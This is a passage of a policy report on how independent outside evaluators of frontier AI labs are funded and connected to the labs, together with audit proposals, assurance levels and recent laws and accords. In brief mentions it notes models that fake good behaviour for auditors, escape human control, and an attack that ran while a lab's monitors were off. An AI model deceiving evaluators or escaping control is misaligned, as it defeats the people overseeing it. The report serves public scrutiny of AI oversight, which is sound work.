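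According to a post by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census on 30 September 2026. Testimony puts a forecast on the public record, much as formal comments did for the air-pollution scientists' advice, but senators, unlike the EPA, have no duty to respond.

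## Who funds these institutions, and how close they are to the labs

A senator who hears Kokotajlo testify, or an MP who reads METR's assessment of Anthropic, may reasonably wonder whom the witness depends on. The usual answer is that the institution is independent, which can mean four different things:

- No lab pays the institution.
- None of its donors gains when a lab does well.
- Its staff have no close personal ties to lab employees and are not hoping for a job at a lab.
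- It can do its work without a lab's permission.

METR takes no money from labs but needs their permission for its most important work. The AI Futures Project can work without anyone's permission, but its main funder gets most of its money from an early investor in Anthropic. Both can truthfully call themselves independent, so readers deciding how far to trust them need to consider funding and the need for permission separately.

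### Cash, tokens and gifts from lab employees

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, including grants from the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding programme hosted by the conference organisation TED. METR also receives some public money. It lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. Under that contract, METR advises the office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

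METR's European contract is with the AI Office. The office has also held a workshop on what should qualify an outside evaluator as competent and independent, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. METR therefore works for an authority whose rules could increase demand for METR's services. A lab that disliked a finding might point this out, but the AI Office has no model to launch and little to gain from a flattering report.

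METR has become stricter about donations from lab employees. In an earlier appeal, it said it was open to them if the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. Including directed donations matters because wealthy employees often give through charitable funds they advise, which a ban on personal gifts alone would miss.

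Transluce, one of the evaluators in OpenAI's pilot, still accepts such gifts. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6%, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce therefore entered the pilot with far more money from the staff of a close rival than from OpenAI's own staff, so a suspicious reader could fear that it would be too harsh on OpenAI as easily as too lenient. The figures also suggest how much money METR's rule may cost it, since these donations made up more than a third of Transluce's revenue.

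Kahn reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million target by its launch in January 2026. The full amount would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year including running costs. That figure seems more reasonable given that METR says soaring pay at AI companies limits its own recruiting. AVERI's donors include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, who also supports METR, and current and former lab employees below executive rank. Brundage told Kahn that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

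That may well be true, and one engineer's donation seems unlikely to give a lab control over AVERI. Brundage also says that no donor provides a majority of its funding. But labs pay their staff partly in shares, so an employee who sincerely wants more scrutiny may still lose money if that scrutiny hurts the company.

AVERI avoids taking cash from the labs but accepts free credits for using their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview. The digest reports that six labs have given credits. Two weeks earlier, Brundage had named five that had offered them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. His list is safer to rely on because it is first-hand.

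Free use matters more for METR, which acknowledges receiving "significant free tokens". Labs charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text. Gyges points out that METR could in theory sell the tokens it receives for many millions of dollars, though he is sure that it never would. His objection is correct for the tokens METR uses in its own research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for. It is weak for the tokens used in evaluations, because providing those is like lending a safety institute a car for a crash test, which does not subsidise the institute. Publishing the tokens' value, with the two uses shown separately, would let readers see how large the subsidy is.

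The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor, and the rest from smaller gifts and grants. It doesn't name this donor in its account of its funding, so readers can't check whether the donor owns shares in a lab.

### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Several funders of the early work on AI risk also invested in Anthropic. In May 2021 the company raised $124 million in its first large investment round. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. All three also fund AI safety through charities that support the outside institutions.

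| Donor | Link to a lab | Institutions it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Its main backer, Tallinn, led Anthropic's 2021 round | AI Futures Project, METR |
| Coefficient Giving | Its main backers, Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, invested in Anthropic | AVERI, Epoch AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | Its co-founder Schmidt invested in Anthropic and made his fortune at Google | METR |
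| Individuals from Jane Street | Their employer, a trading firm, bought Anthropic shares in 2024 | METR |
| Lab employees | Labs pay them partly in shares | AVERI, Transluce |

A hypothetical donor with half a percent of Anthropic, which Gyges describes as a trillion-dollar business, would own shares worth $5 billion. If an evaluator's report lowered the share price by 2%, the donor would lose $100 million, twenty times a $5 million grant to that evaluator. The donor would therefore have a strong financial reason to prefer a more favorable report.

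Funding biases a report only if the donor pressures the evaluator, or if the staff guess what the donor wants and write accordingly. Bak-Coleman says his argument concerns the structure of the funding, not anyone's actions or intentions. He asks readers to imagine oil companies whose investors fund a charity, which funds the groups that inspect the oil companies. Few people would call those inspectors independent, even if nobody had ever caught them softening a report.

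He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This is a partial answer, because donors can no longer get richer from shares they have given away. But if the charity keeps the shares, its grant budget rises and falls with the share price, and the evaluators it funds have an interest in that budget.

The donors' convictions also conflict with their investments. Tallinn has warned about the dangers of AI for well over a decade and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The AI Futures Project would be unlikely to please him by playing down the risks. Organisations that depend on donations from people worried about AI have a reason to keep them worried, and for a forecaster that incentive is probably stronger than any wish to protect Anthropic's share price.

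The charity Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center when METR was still a team inside it. Gyges says that METR has mostly cut that tie, but that its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but concedes that he can't prove it. The payment may have a more ordinary explanation, since METR and RAND already had a joint project backed by the Audacious Project. Still, METR names neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving in its public list of supporters, which ends with "many others". Readers would learn more from a complete list with amounts.

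Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving's donations for 2026 total about $26 million, of which $22.7 million arrived in October. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's pace relied on a version of Epoch's index, so the same donors can fund both an evaluator and the tools it uses. Donors could influence the index less easily than a judgement of risk, because outsiders can recompute the scores of public models.

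### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, the former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient Giving. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at the company under audit would normally have to step aside, as would one whose managers had that kind of history with the company's managers. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic by that standard, and he challenges it to let an accounting firm review its conflicts of interest in public.

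METR would lose little by accepting the challenge. Its present disclosure of "strong social ties" is too vague for readers to tell whether two evaluators have friends at Anthropic or the whole team does. The review would replace it with an outsider's judgement of how many of those ties mattered, though it would not show whether METR's findings were right.

Bak-Coleman traces similar connections across the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard. After leaving OpenAI, Page Hedley worked at a research centre at Georgetown University, then in Longview Philanthropy's AI programme and at the Forecasting Research Institute, before co-founding Guidelight. Longview's pooled funds support METR. Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer and now a member of its board, was a founding adviser to Transluce. When one of these organisations vouches for another,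 the endorsement may therefore come from a former colleague or grant-maker. None of these connections is improper, and a career like Hedley's is good preparation for the job.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026, Axios) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too closely tied to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers and has financed much of the research on AI risk.

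These two complaints imply opposite errors, since an evaluator who is too friendly with Anthropic would play down its dangers and a committed member of a movement that fears AI would play them up. Both could be true of different people, or of one person on different questions, but a critic who makes both complaints at once should say which way the reports are wrong. METR's published work offers some evidence against each. In one review, METR disputed Anthropic's account of its early-warning threshold, which an evaluator protecting the company would have let pass, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low.

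Curi's most specific example is that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano. Christiano founded the center from which METR emerged and has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The investigators published their findings on 26 August 2026, and Axios reported his appointment two weeks later. A METR spokesperson responded that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended.

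The spokesperson's reply, as Axios gave it, is accurate but does not say whether the couple knew during the investigation that the appointment was likely. They may have known, because organisations rarely appoint a board member without earlier discussions. If they did know, the investigators should have told readers. If OpenAI first approached Christiano after 26 August, there was no conflict of this kind at the time. METR or the foundation could settle the matter by saying when OpenAI first approached him.

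The findings contradicted OpenAI's first account of the attack, and nothing in them looks like a favour to the company. The marriage did not involve the other two lead authors. The investigators did not judge how well OpenAI had handled the incident, but the agreed scope would have prevented any investigator from doing so, even one with no personal ties.

AI companies and safety officials make a broader defence, arguing that the research community has always been small and close-knit and that former lab staff are well suited to evaluate models. METR's staff page supports the first point. It now lists Ryan Greenblatt, who had joined the Hugging Face investigation from Redwood Research, which makes the involvement of a second organisation slightly less reassuring. The small size of the field explains why these ties exist, but it does not reduce their effect on a report.

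One way around the shortage is to combine people with different skills. Brundage told Kahn that he would build teams from an audit firm, a cybersecurity testing company, a safety nonprofit and a university. The auditor might not understand how a model fakes good behaviour, but would probably notice a missing record and would have fewer friends at the lab. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks labs to admit several evaluation organisations and encourage them to report where their conclusions differ. Published disagreement would be useful evidence that an evaluator's friendships with lab staff had not determined the results.

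The alternatives under discussion in September had conflicts of interest that were hardly less serious. The White House favoured letting the industry find ways to police itself. Elon Musk, who runs a lab, suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models, which would make the reviewers rivals of the labs instead of friends. Contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems, but for paying clients.

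Official appointment would not remove conflicts of interest either. The United Nations acknowledged such conflicts on its own AI panel after Byline Times reported the panel's close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*).

### What the conflict rules catch

Bak-Coleman quotes the test METR uses in its conflict-of-interest policy. Staff write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading it. METR tries to remove conflicts where it can and promises to disclose the rest in its reports. In principle, the test covers a cousin, a job offer or an old friendship. Its weakness is that staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction, and people who have worked in a small field for years may find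 its friendships too normal to mention.

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, instead supplies a checklist. It also requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, searched the 19-page document for conflicts that an evaluator could have without breaking a specific rule.

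| Possible conflict | Treatment in AEF-1 | A case it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at the lab or a direct competitor | The checklist has a question on it | None known |
| Recent job or consulting work | No specific question | Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI |
| Job offer | No specific question | A member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there |
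| Relatives | The focus is on shares that a spouse, partner or dependant owns | An investigator's husband later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation |
| Control by a competitor | No ban, but evaluators must disclose a competitor's shareholding | Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI |
| Donors' shares in labs | No duty to disclose them, in Bak-Coleman's reading | Most of the donors in the table above |
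| Hope of future access | No remedy | Every evaluator that works inside a lab |

The gap on recent employment is the easiest to close. The checklist's question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the lab or its direct competitors, so someone who resigned last week can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals solved this problem long ago by setting a period that disclosures must cover. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* treats any competing interest from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Cunningham's time at OpenAI would fall well within that period, and Bak-Coleman found no mention of it in the checklist for METR's Frontier Risk Report. His former job was public knowledge, so METR was not hiding it, but readers of the report shouldn't need to look up the careers of everyone who worked on it.

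METR correctly answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist question about simultaneous employment, but it followed its own practice and separately disclosed the job discussion at Anthropic, which the checklist's questions did not cover. AEF-1 also has a general clause that requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts clearly, and METR's disclosure arguably satisfied it. Bak-Coleman is right that the specific questions have gaps, but he gives this clause too little weight. A less scrupulous evaluator could still read the clause narrowly and answer only the specific questions.

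Rules about relatives are harder to write, because they have to limit which relatives they cover. Transluce, whose policy follows AEF-1, bars anyone from evaluating a lab in which they, their spouse or partner, or their dependants have a significant financial interest. This rule is clear, but it would miss a sister's shares, as Bak-Coleman points out about AEF-1 using an invented pair of siblings. It would also miss the seat on the foundation's board, because that is a position of authority and not a shareholding. A better rule would cover close relatives' jobs and board seats as well as their shares.

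Goodfire's position is unusual because one of its investors competes with its client, OpenAI. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, well before Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. Bak-Coleman notes that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, under which a panellist with ties to a competing manufacturer may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. OpenAI knows who Goodfire's investors are and can protect itself, but the public can't tell as easily whether a rival's money has influenced a finding.

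The evaluators also wrote the rules for their own independence, which is awkward. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and AVERI staff helped draft the standard. Professions often begin this way, and Brundage himself calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard". Bak-Coleman's complaint that the drafters ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest is more damaging, because medical researchers have spent decades finding out which conflicts a disclosure form tends to miss.

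### The wish to be invited back

The best evidence that dependence has changed what an evaluator wrote involves reliance on future access. The Hugging Face investigators admitted that concern about future investigations had affected some of their drafting. Their admission did not mention donors or friends at a lab.

METR is the most exposed of the four institutions to pressure from the companies, because it needs their cooperation to work inside them. The risk of losing access has not silenced it, since it publicly criticized Anthropic's redactions, but outsiders can't know what it would have written if its future access were guaranteed.

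The payment model can make this pressure worse. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Those rules prevent a lab from buying a particular finding, but a lab that dislikes a finding can still take its next contract elsewhere. An evaluator in Apollo's position would then lose income as well as access, while METR would lose access and its free tokens.

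| | Payment from labs | Donors with a stake | Personal and career ties | Need for labs' permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No cash, but free tokens | Several | Many, which it discloses in general terms | High for work inside companies |
| AVERI | Avoids cash, but takes credits | Coefficient Giving and lab employees | Founder spent seven years at OpenAI | Low, except for pilot audits |
| AI Futures Project | None known | Main funder, plus one unnamed donor | Founder came from OpenAI, most staff did not | None |
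| Guidelight | Unclear | Unclear | Founder worked at OpenAI and at a charity that funds METR | None |

The AI Futures Project's independence from the labs is limited, because even a forecaster that never asks a lab for anything can depend on a group that does. The project changed its forecasts in November largely because of what METR had learned inside Anthropic.

### Remedies

Fuller disclosure is the easiest remedy and requires no law. METR could put a value on its tokens, and all the institutions could publish what share of their income comes from each large donor and which of those donors own shares in a lab. Transluce has published its percentages, which shows that an evaluator can disclose an uncomfortable figure and keep working. Disclosure helps readers discount a report, but it doesn't make the report more accurate. It can even make it less accurate if the evaluator feels that an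 admitted conflict no longer needs fixing.

Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that arise from people's careers. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company for a year if someone who worked on the company's audit has become one of its top financial officers. A similar rule could bar people who leave Anthropic for METR from working on Anthropic's models for a year or two. They could still work on Google's or OpenAI's models, but any Anthropic shares they had kept would give them a stake in a competitor.

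That restriction would lose much of the value of such recruits, because it depends on their recent knowledge of a lab, and that knowledge fades within months. A ban only on voting or signing off, like the one for the heart panels, would keep more of that value, since newcomers could still tell colleagues where to look without deciding how serious a finding was.

It is harder to stop evaluators from moving to the labs they have assessed. California, where METR is based, voids most contracts that prevent people from taking another job, so METR probably could not impose a waiting period on its own staff. A statute could impose one, but it would make evaluation a less attractive career in a field where the labs already pay more. Requiring evaluators to report any job discussion with a lab at once and leave the assessment would cover the weeks when a conflict of interest is most dangerous, and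 would discourage far fewer people from becoming evaluators.

Pooling money weakens the financial link between a lab and its evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that invests $20 billion a year would pay $10 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would also rotate after a set period, so that none became attached to a single company.

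Anthropic could evidently afford to contribute, since its planned spending on its work with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the top of that range. But a pooled fund would require the company to give up its choice of evaluators, which it may value more than the money. Rotation is also limited in practice, because there are few qualified evaluators and a new team needs months to learn how a lab works. If the fund is voluntary, a lab can stop contributing when it dislikes the findings.

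The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* develops the idea further, proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The assignment is the most valuable part, because evaluators who get their next job from the clearinghouse, whatever the last lab thought of their work, have much less reason to be lenient. Disclosure and cooling-off periods can't weaken an evaluator's wish to be invited back. Assignment would not help with donors' shareholdings or old friendships, so accreditation would need rules on both.

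Full public funding would free evaluators from both labs and wealthy donors, but it would make them depend on politicians. Wheeler ended the air-pollution panel with just a press release. The federation's proposal favors private auditors under government oversight over government inspectors, on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. Mixed funding may be safer than public or private money alone, because an evaluator with a public grant, several foundations and a share of a compulsory levy could keep operating if it lost any one of them. METR already has a public grant and funding from several foundations.

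A poorly designed system could also make things worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that it might protect AI companies more than people. After an accident, a lab could show a court or a customer a certificate from an accredited auditor, even if the audit had covered only the questions the lab was willing to answer. The fees in the clearinghouse proposal are also optional, so the labs with the most to hide could stay out unless Congress made participation compulsory.

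## Audit proposals, warnings and what governments have done with them

AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, published a detailed proposal for auditing frontier labs when it launched in January 2026. It covers what auditors should examine and what they can take on trust, which determine whether a certificate protects the public or only the lab. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts verify the labs' claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would see confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. Several of the more than 40 co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to get more work if the idea succeeds.

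### What an audit would cover

Auditors would examine four kinds of risk:

- People may deliberately misuse a model, for example to attack a computer network or develop a biological weapon.
- A model may do harm that neither its developer nor its user intended, such as deleting important files or escaping human control.
- Thieves or saboteurs may steal a model, tamper with it or take users' data.
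- People may come to harm through their relationship with an AI system, for example by becoming emotionally dependent on it.

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. The list covered every entry except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little damage. This is a fair test of whether the list covers familiar accidents, but past incidents can't show whether it covers new kinds of catastrophe. The list also leaves out slow social changes, such as job losses or the decline of skills that people stop practising, because an auditor can't easily trace them to one company's decisions.

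The proposal's most distinctive recommendation is that auditors examine the whole company. An auditor who tests one model thoroughly may judge it correctly and still be wrong about the company, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A lab runs dozens of models and versions at once, and the one it shows to auditors may be the best behaved. The same model can also suddenly become more dangerous if an engineer relaxes a filter or gives it a new tool. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. A lab may also guard its public product well but store the model so carelessly that a thief could run it without safeguards.

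The attack on Hugging Face six months later was an example. It came mainly from an internal prototype, and OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the tests involved. An auditor who had examined only OpenAI's products would have missed both the prototype's role and the lack of monitoring.

A full audit would cover the lab's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Interviews and meeting minutes can show who has the authority to delay a launch, and whether staff follow the written rules when a deadline is close.

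### Four levels of assurance

No auditor can check everything, so the proposal grades audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. The dates and costs in the table are rough estimates from January 2026.

| AI Assurance Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
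| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; deeper technical access, samples of training logs, computing and incident records, interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't trying to deceive | $1 million or more | First half of 2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
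| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on the chips themselves, unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

Suppose a lab claims that it tested for dangerous abilities in every large model it trained last quarter. At AAL-1, the auditor tests the models the lab shows it and accepts a written statement that there are no others. The auditor can truthfully report that it found no untested model, but it had almost no chance of finding one that the lab wanted to hide.

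At AAL-3 the auditor would also account for the lab's computing power. A lab with 100,000 chips, for example, has 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter. If its records list 5.2 million for serving customers, 2.4 million for training runs the auditor knows about, 0.9 million for small experiments, and 0.3 million for repairs and idle time, then 0.2 million are unexplained. That is too few to hide the training of a large model if training one takes at least 0.5 million. The auditor would still have to compare the records with the machines' logs, in case someone had labelled a large run as a set of small experiments.

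At AAL-4 the auditor would also doubt the figure of 100,000, since the lab might have an undeclared data centre. It would inspect sites without notice, test chips for tampering and reward employees who reported hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat. The treaty in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* would need something similar.

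They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading labs. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's longer stay at Anthropic in 2026 matched an AAL-2 audit in its interviews, internal records and duration, but lacked the required access to unreleased models. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were closer to AAL-1. Even the most intrusive work so far therefore falls short of the levels designed to catch a lab that tries to deceive its auditor.

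AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the lab pay the auditor. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would not meet that condition, no matter how much Accenture's staff were allowed to see.

### Objections and AVERI's answers

**Too few people can do the audits.** An auditor needs to understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and sometimes biology. AVERI would have a lead auditor assemble a team from several organisations, and would train academics, who have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. Its rules on independence make the shortage worse, because many experts own shares in a lab or recently left one. AVERI would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the lab they audit. Recent lab employees could still contribute as specialists with a narrow task.

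That would help with staffing, but training takes time, and demand could grow faster than the supply of good auditors. Brundage wants to avoid a rush of low-grade audits done to meet unrealistic deadlines. AVERI therefore proposes regular public reports on how many audits the field can handle and how good those audits are, which legislators could consult before making audits compulsory.

Some qualified firms may also refuse the most dangerous clients. A small auditor could face a lawsuit it couldn't afford to defend if its unfavorable finding caused a lab's share price to fall. AVERI suggests legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. It warns against making the protection so broad that neither the lab nor the auditor would be liable for harm.

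**Nobody has settled the standards for AI audits.** A detailed checklist would soon be out of date, and labs would learn to satisfy it without becoming safer. A vague standard would let a lab shop around for a lenient auditor. AVERI proposes fixing general aims, letting the methods change, and creating a body to oversee the auditors. It would model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress set up after the Enron scandal. Inspectors could give a second team the same evidence and see whether it reached the same conclusion.

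The accounting board's findings show how much work such a body would have. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits reviewed, though the inspectors choose many of those audits because the risk of error is high. These failures might have stayed hidden without the board, but auditors were still making them after two decades of inspections.

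An oversight board also can't supply a missing safety standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy and say little about how strict it must be, but recommend no particular way for governments to fix this. This is the largest gap in the proposal, though it is hard to blame AVERI for not settling a question on which the researchers themselves disagree.

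**Labs have secrets to protect.** Auditors could work on the lab's premises and computers, and only a few of them would see the most sensitive material. Software can also let an outsider test a model without either side seeing the other's data. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The lab's board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary certified as fair by the auditor.

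AVERI would have an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. METR had no arbitrator to turn to when Anthropic removed the evidence behind its findings on automated research. AVERI would also have auditors assume the worst when a lab refused access without a good reason, as financial auditors may when a client withholds records.

**Audits take money and time.** The fees are the weakest objection, since even several million dollars a year is small compared with what Anthropic plans to spend on its work with Accenture. Delay is a stronger objection, because if only careful labs submit to audits, they lose time to less careful rivals. AVERI therefore wants the whole industry to take part. It suggests that governments demand audits when they buy AI for health care or defence, and that insurers consider audits when they set prices. Neither method would reach a lab that sells nothing to governments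 and carries no such insurance, so AVERI also discusses a legal requirement.

### What the laws require

California nearly made audits compulsory before AVERI existed. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both former OpenAI researchers, publicly criticised the company for opposing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. The academics favoured transparency and outside verification in their June 2025 report. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, drew on the report for SB 53, which became law in September 2025. One draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

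An official advisory group therefore had a more visible effect on the California law than the former lab staff did. But its support for outside verification led only to a duty to disclose.

| Measure | What it requires of outside assessment | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators, but need not use any | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
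| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar disclosure, with no compulsory audit | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Signatories must have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions | The European Commission can fine companies that breach the underlying AI Act |
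| White House Accord, signed in September 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator must assess the lab's controls | None |

The European code is the strictest of these on paper. A signatory can skip the outside test if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. This makes the shortage of auditors a legal excuse as well as a practical problem. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

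Both American laws omit AVERI's fourth kind of risk, harm from people's relationship with AI, and the European code covers it only in part.

AVERI's proposal appeared after governments had agreed the two American laws and the European code, so it can't have caused them. METR has a better claim to have influenced them. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety policy and follow it, and the European code asks signatories for a similar document. METR had prototyped such policies in 2023, but most leading labs had adopted one by the time legislators acted, so METR's idea reached the law mainly through the companies. On the four-grade scale, governments have acted on METR's idea, but they have not bound any lab to act on an evaluator's warning.

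Turning a voluntary policy into a legal duty can also weaken it, because a company that can be fined for breaking a commitment has a reason to commit to less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign in which former OpenAI staff have taken part, compared it with the company's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits in the older document to working with third parties on evaluations and tests of its safeguards, but says in the newer one only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The older policy also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers those it releases.

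AVERI has since endorsed two Illinois bills, HB 4705 and SB 3261. An endorsement is weak evidence of influence, even if the bill passes, because it usually comes after the sponsor has written the text. A clause that matched AVERI's proposal and was missing from earlier drafts would be better evidence.

### Testimony to legislatures

Former lab staff have also taken their warnings to Congress. In September 2024 Saunders told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified at the same hearing. Saunders's evidence concerned how the company worked from day to day, so an outsider could not have given it.

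Eight months later Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. He had already written to OpenAI about its confidentiality agreements in August 2024, so the hearing probably strengthened an effort already under way. The 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI* probably did the same in California. It asked for protections that resemble those in SB 53, but SB 1047 had contained whistleblower protections since that February, four months before the letter. The signatories gave legislators real cases to cite, above all Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI.

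Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, just after the White House announced a policy that required nothing of the Senate.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits those that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

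1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company responds.

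This resembles how large companies already organise their financial controls, with internal auditors, external auditors and an audit committee. As AVERI had recommended, it goes beyond testing a finished model, and auditors can report unwelcome findings to the board committee.

The Accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. A company would not breach any duty under the Accord by never commissioning an audit, though it might break other laws if it falsely told customers or investors it had passed one. According to the Accord's text, laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the agreement only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies taking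 responsibility for safety.

The third layer also lacks the details it needs to be meaningful. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the criticism is correct. A three-week AAL-1 audit would apparently satisfy the Accord as fully as a three-year AAL-3 audit.

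The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so at least for now, the companies being audited decide what counts as a good audit. To prevent this, AVERI proposes an oversight board with strong representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

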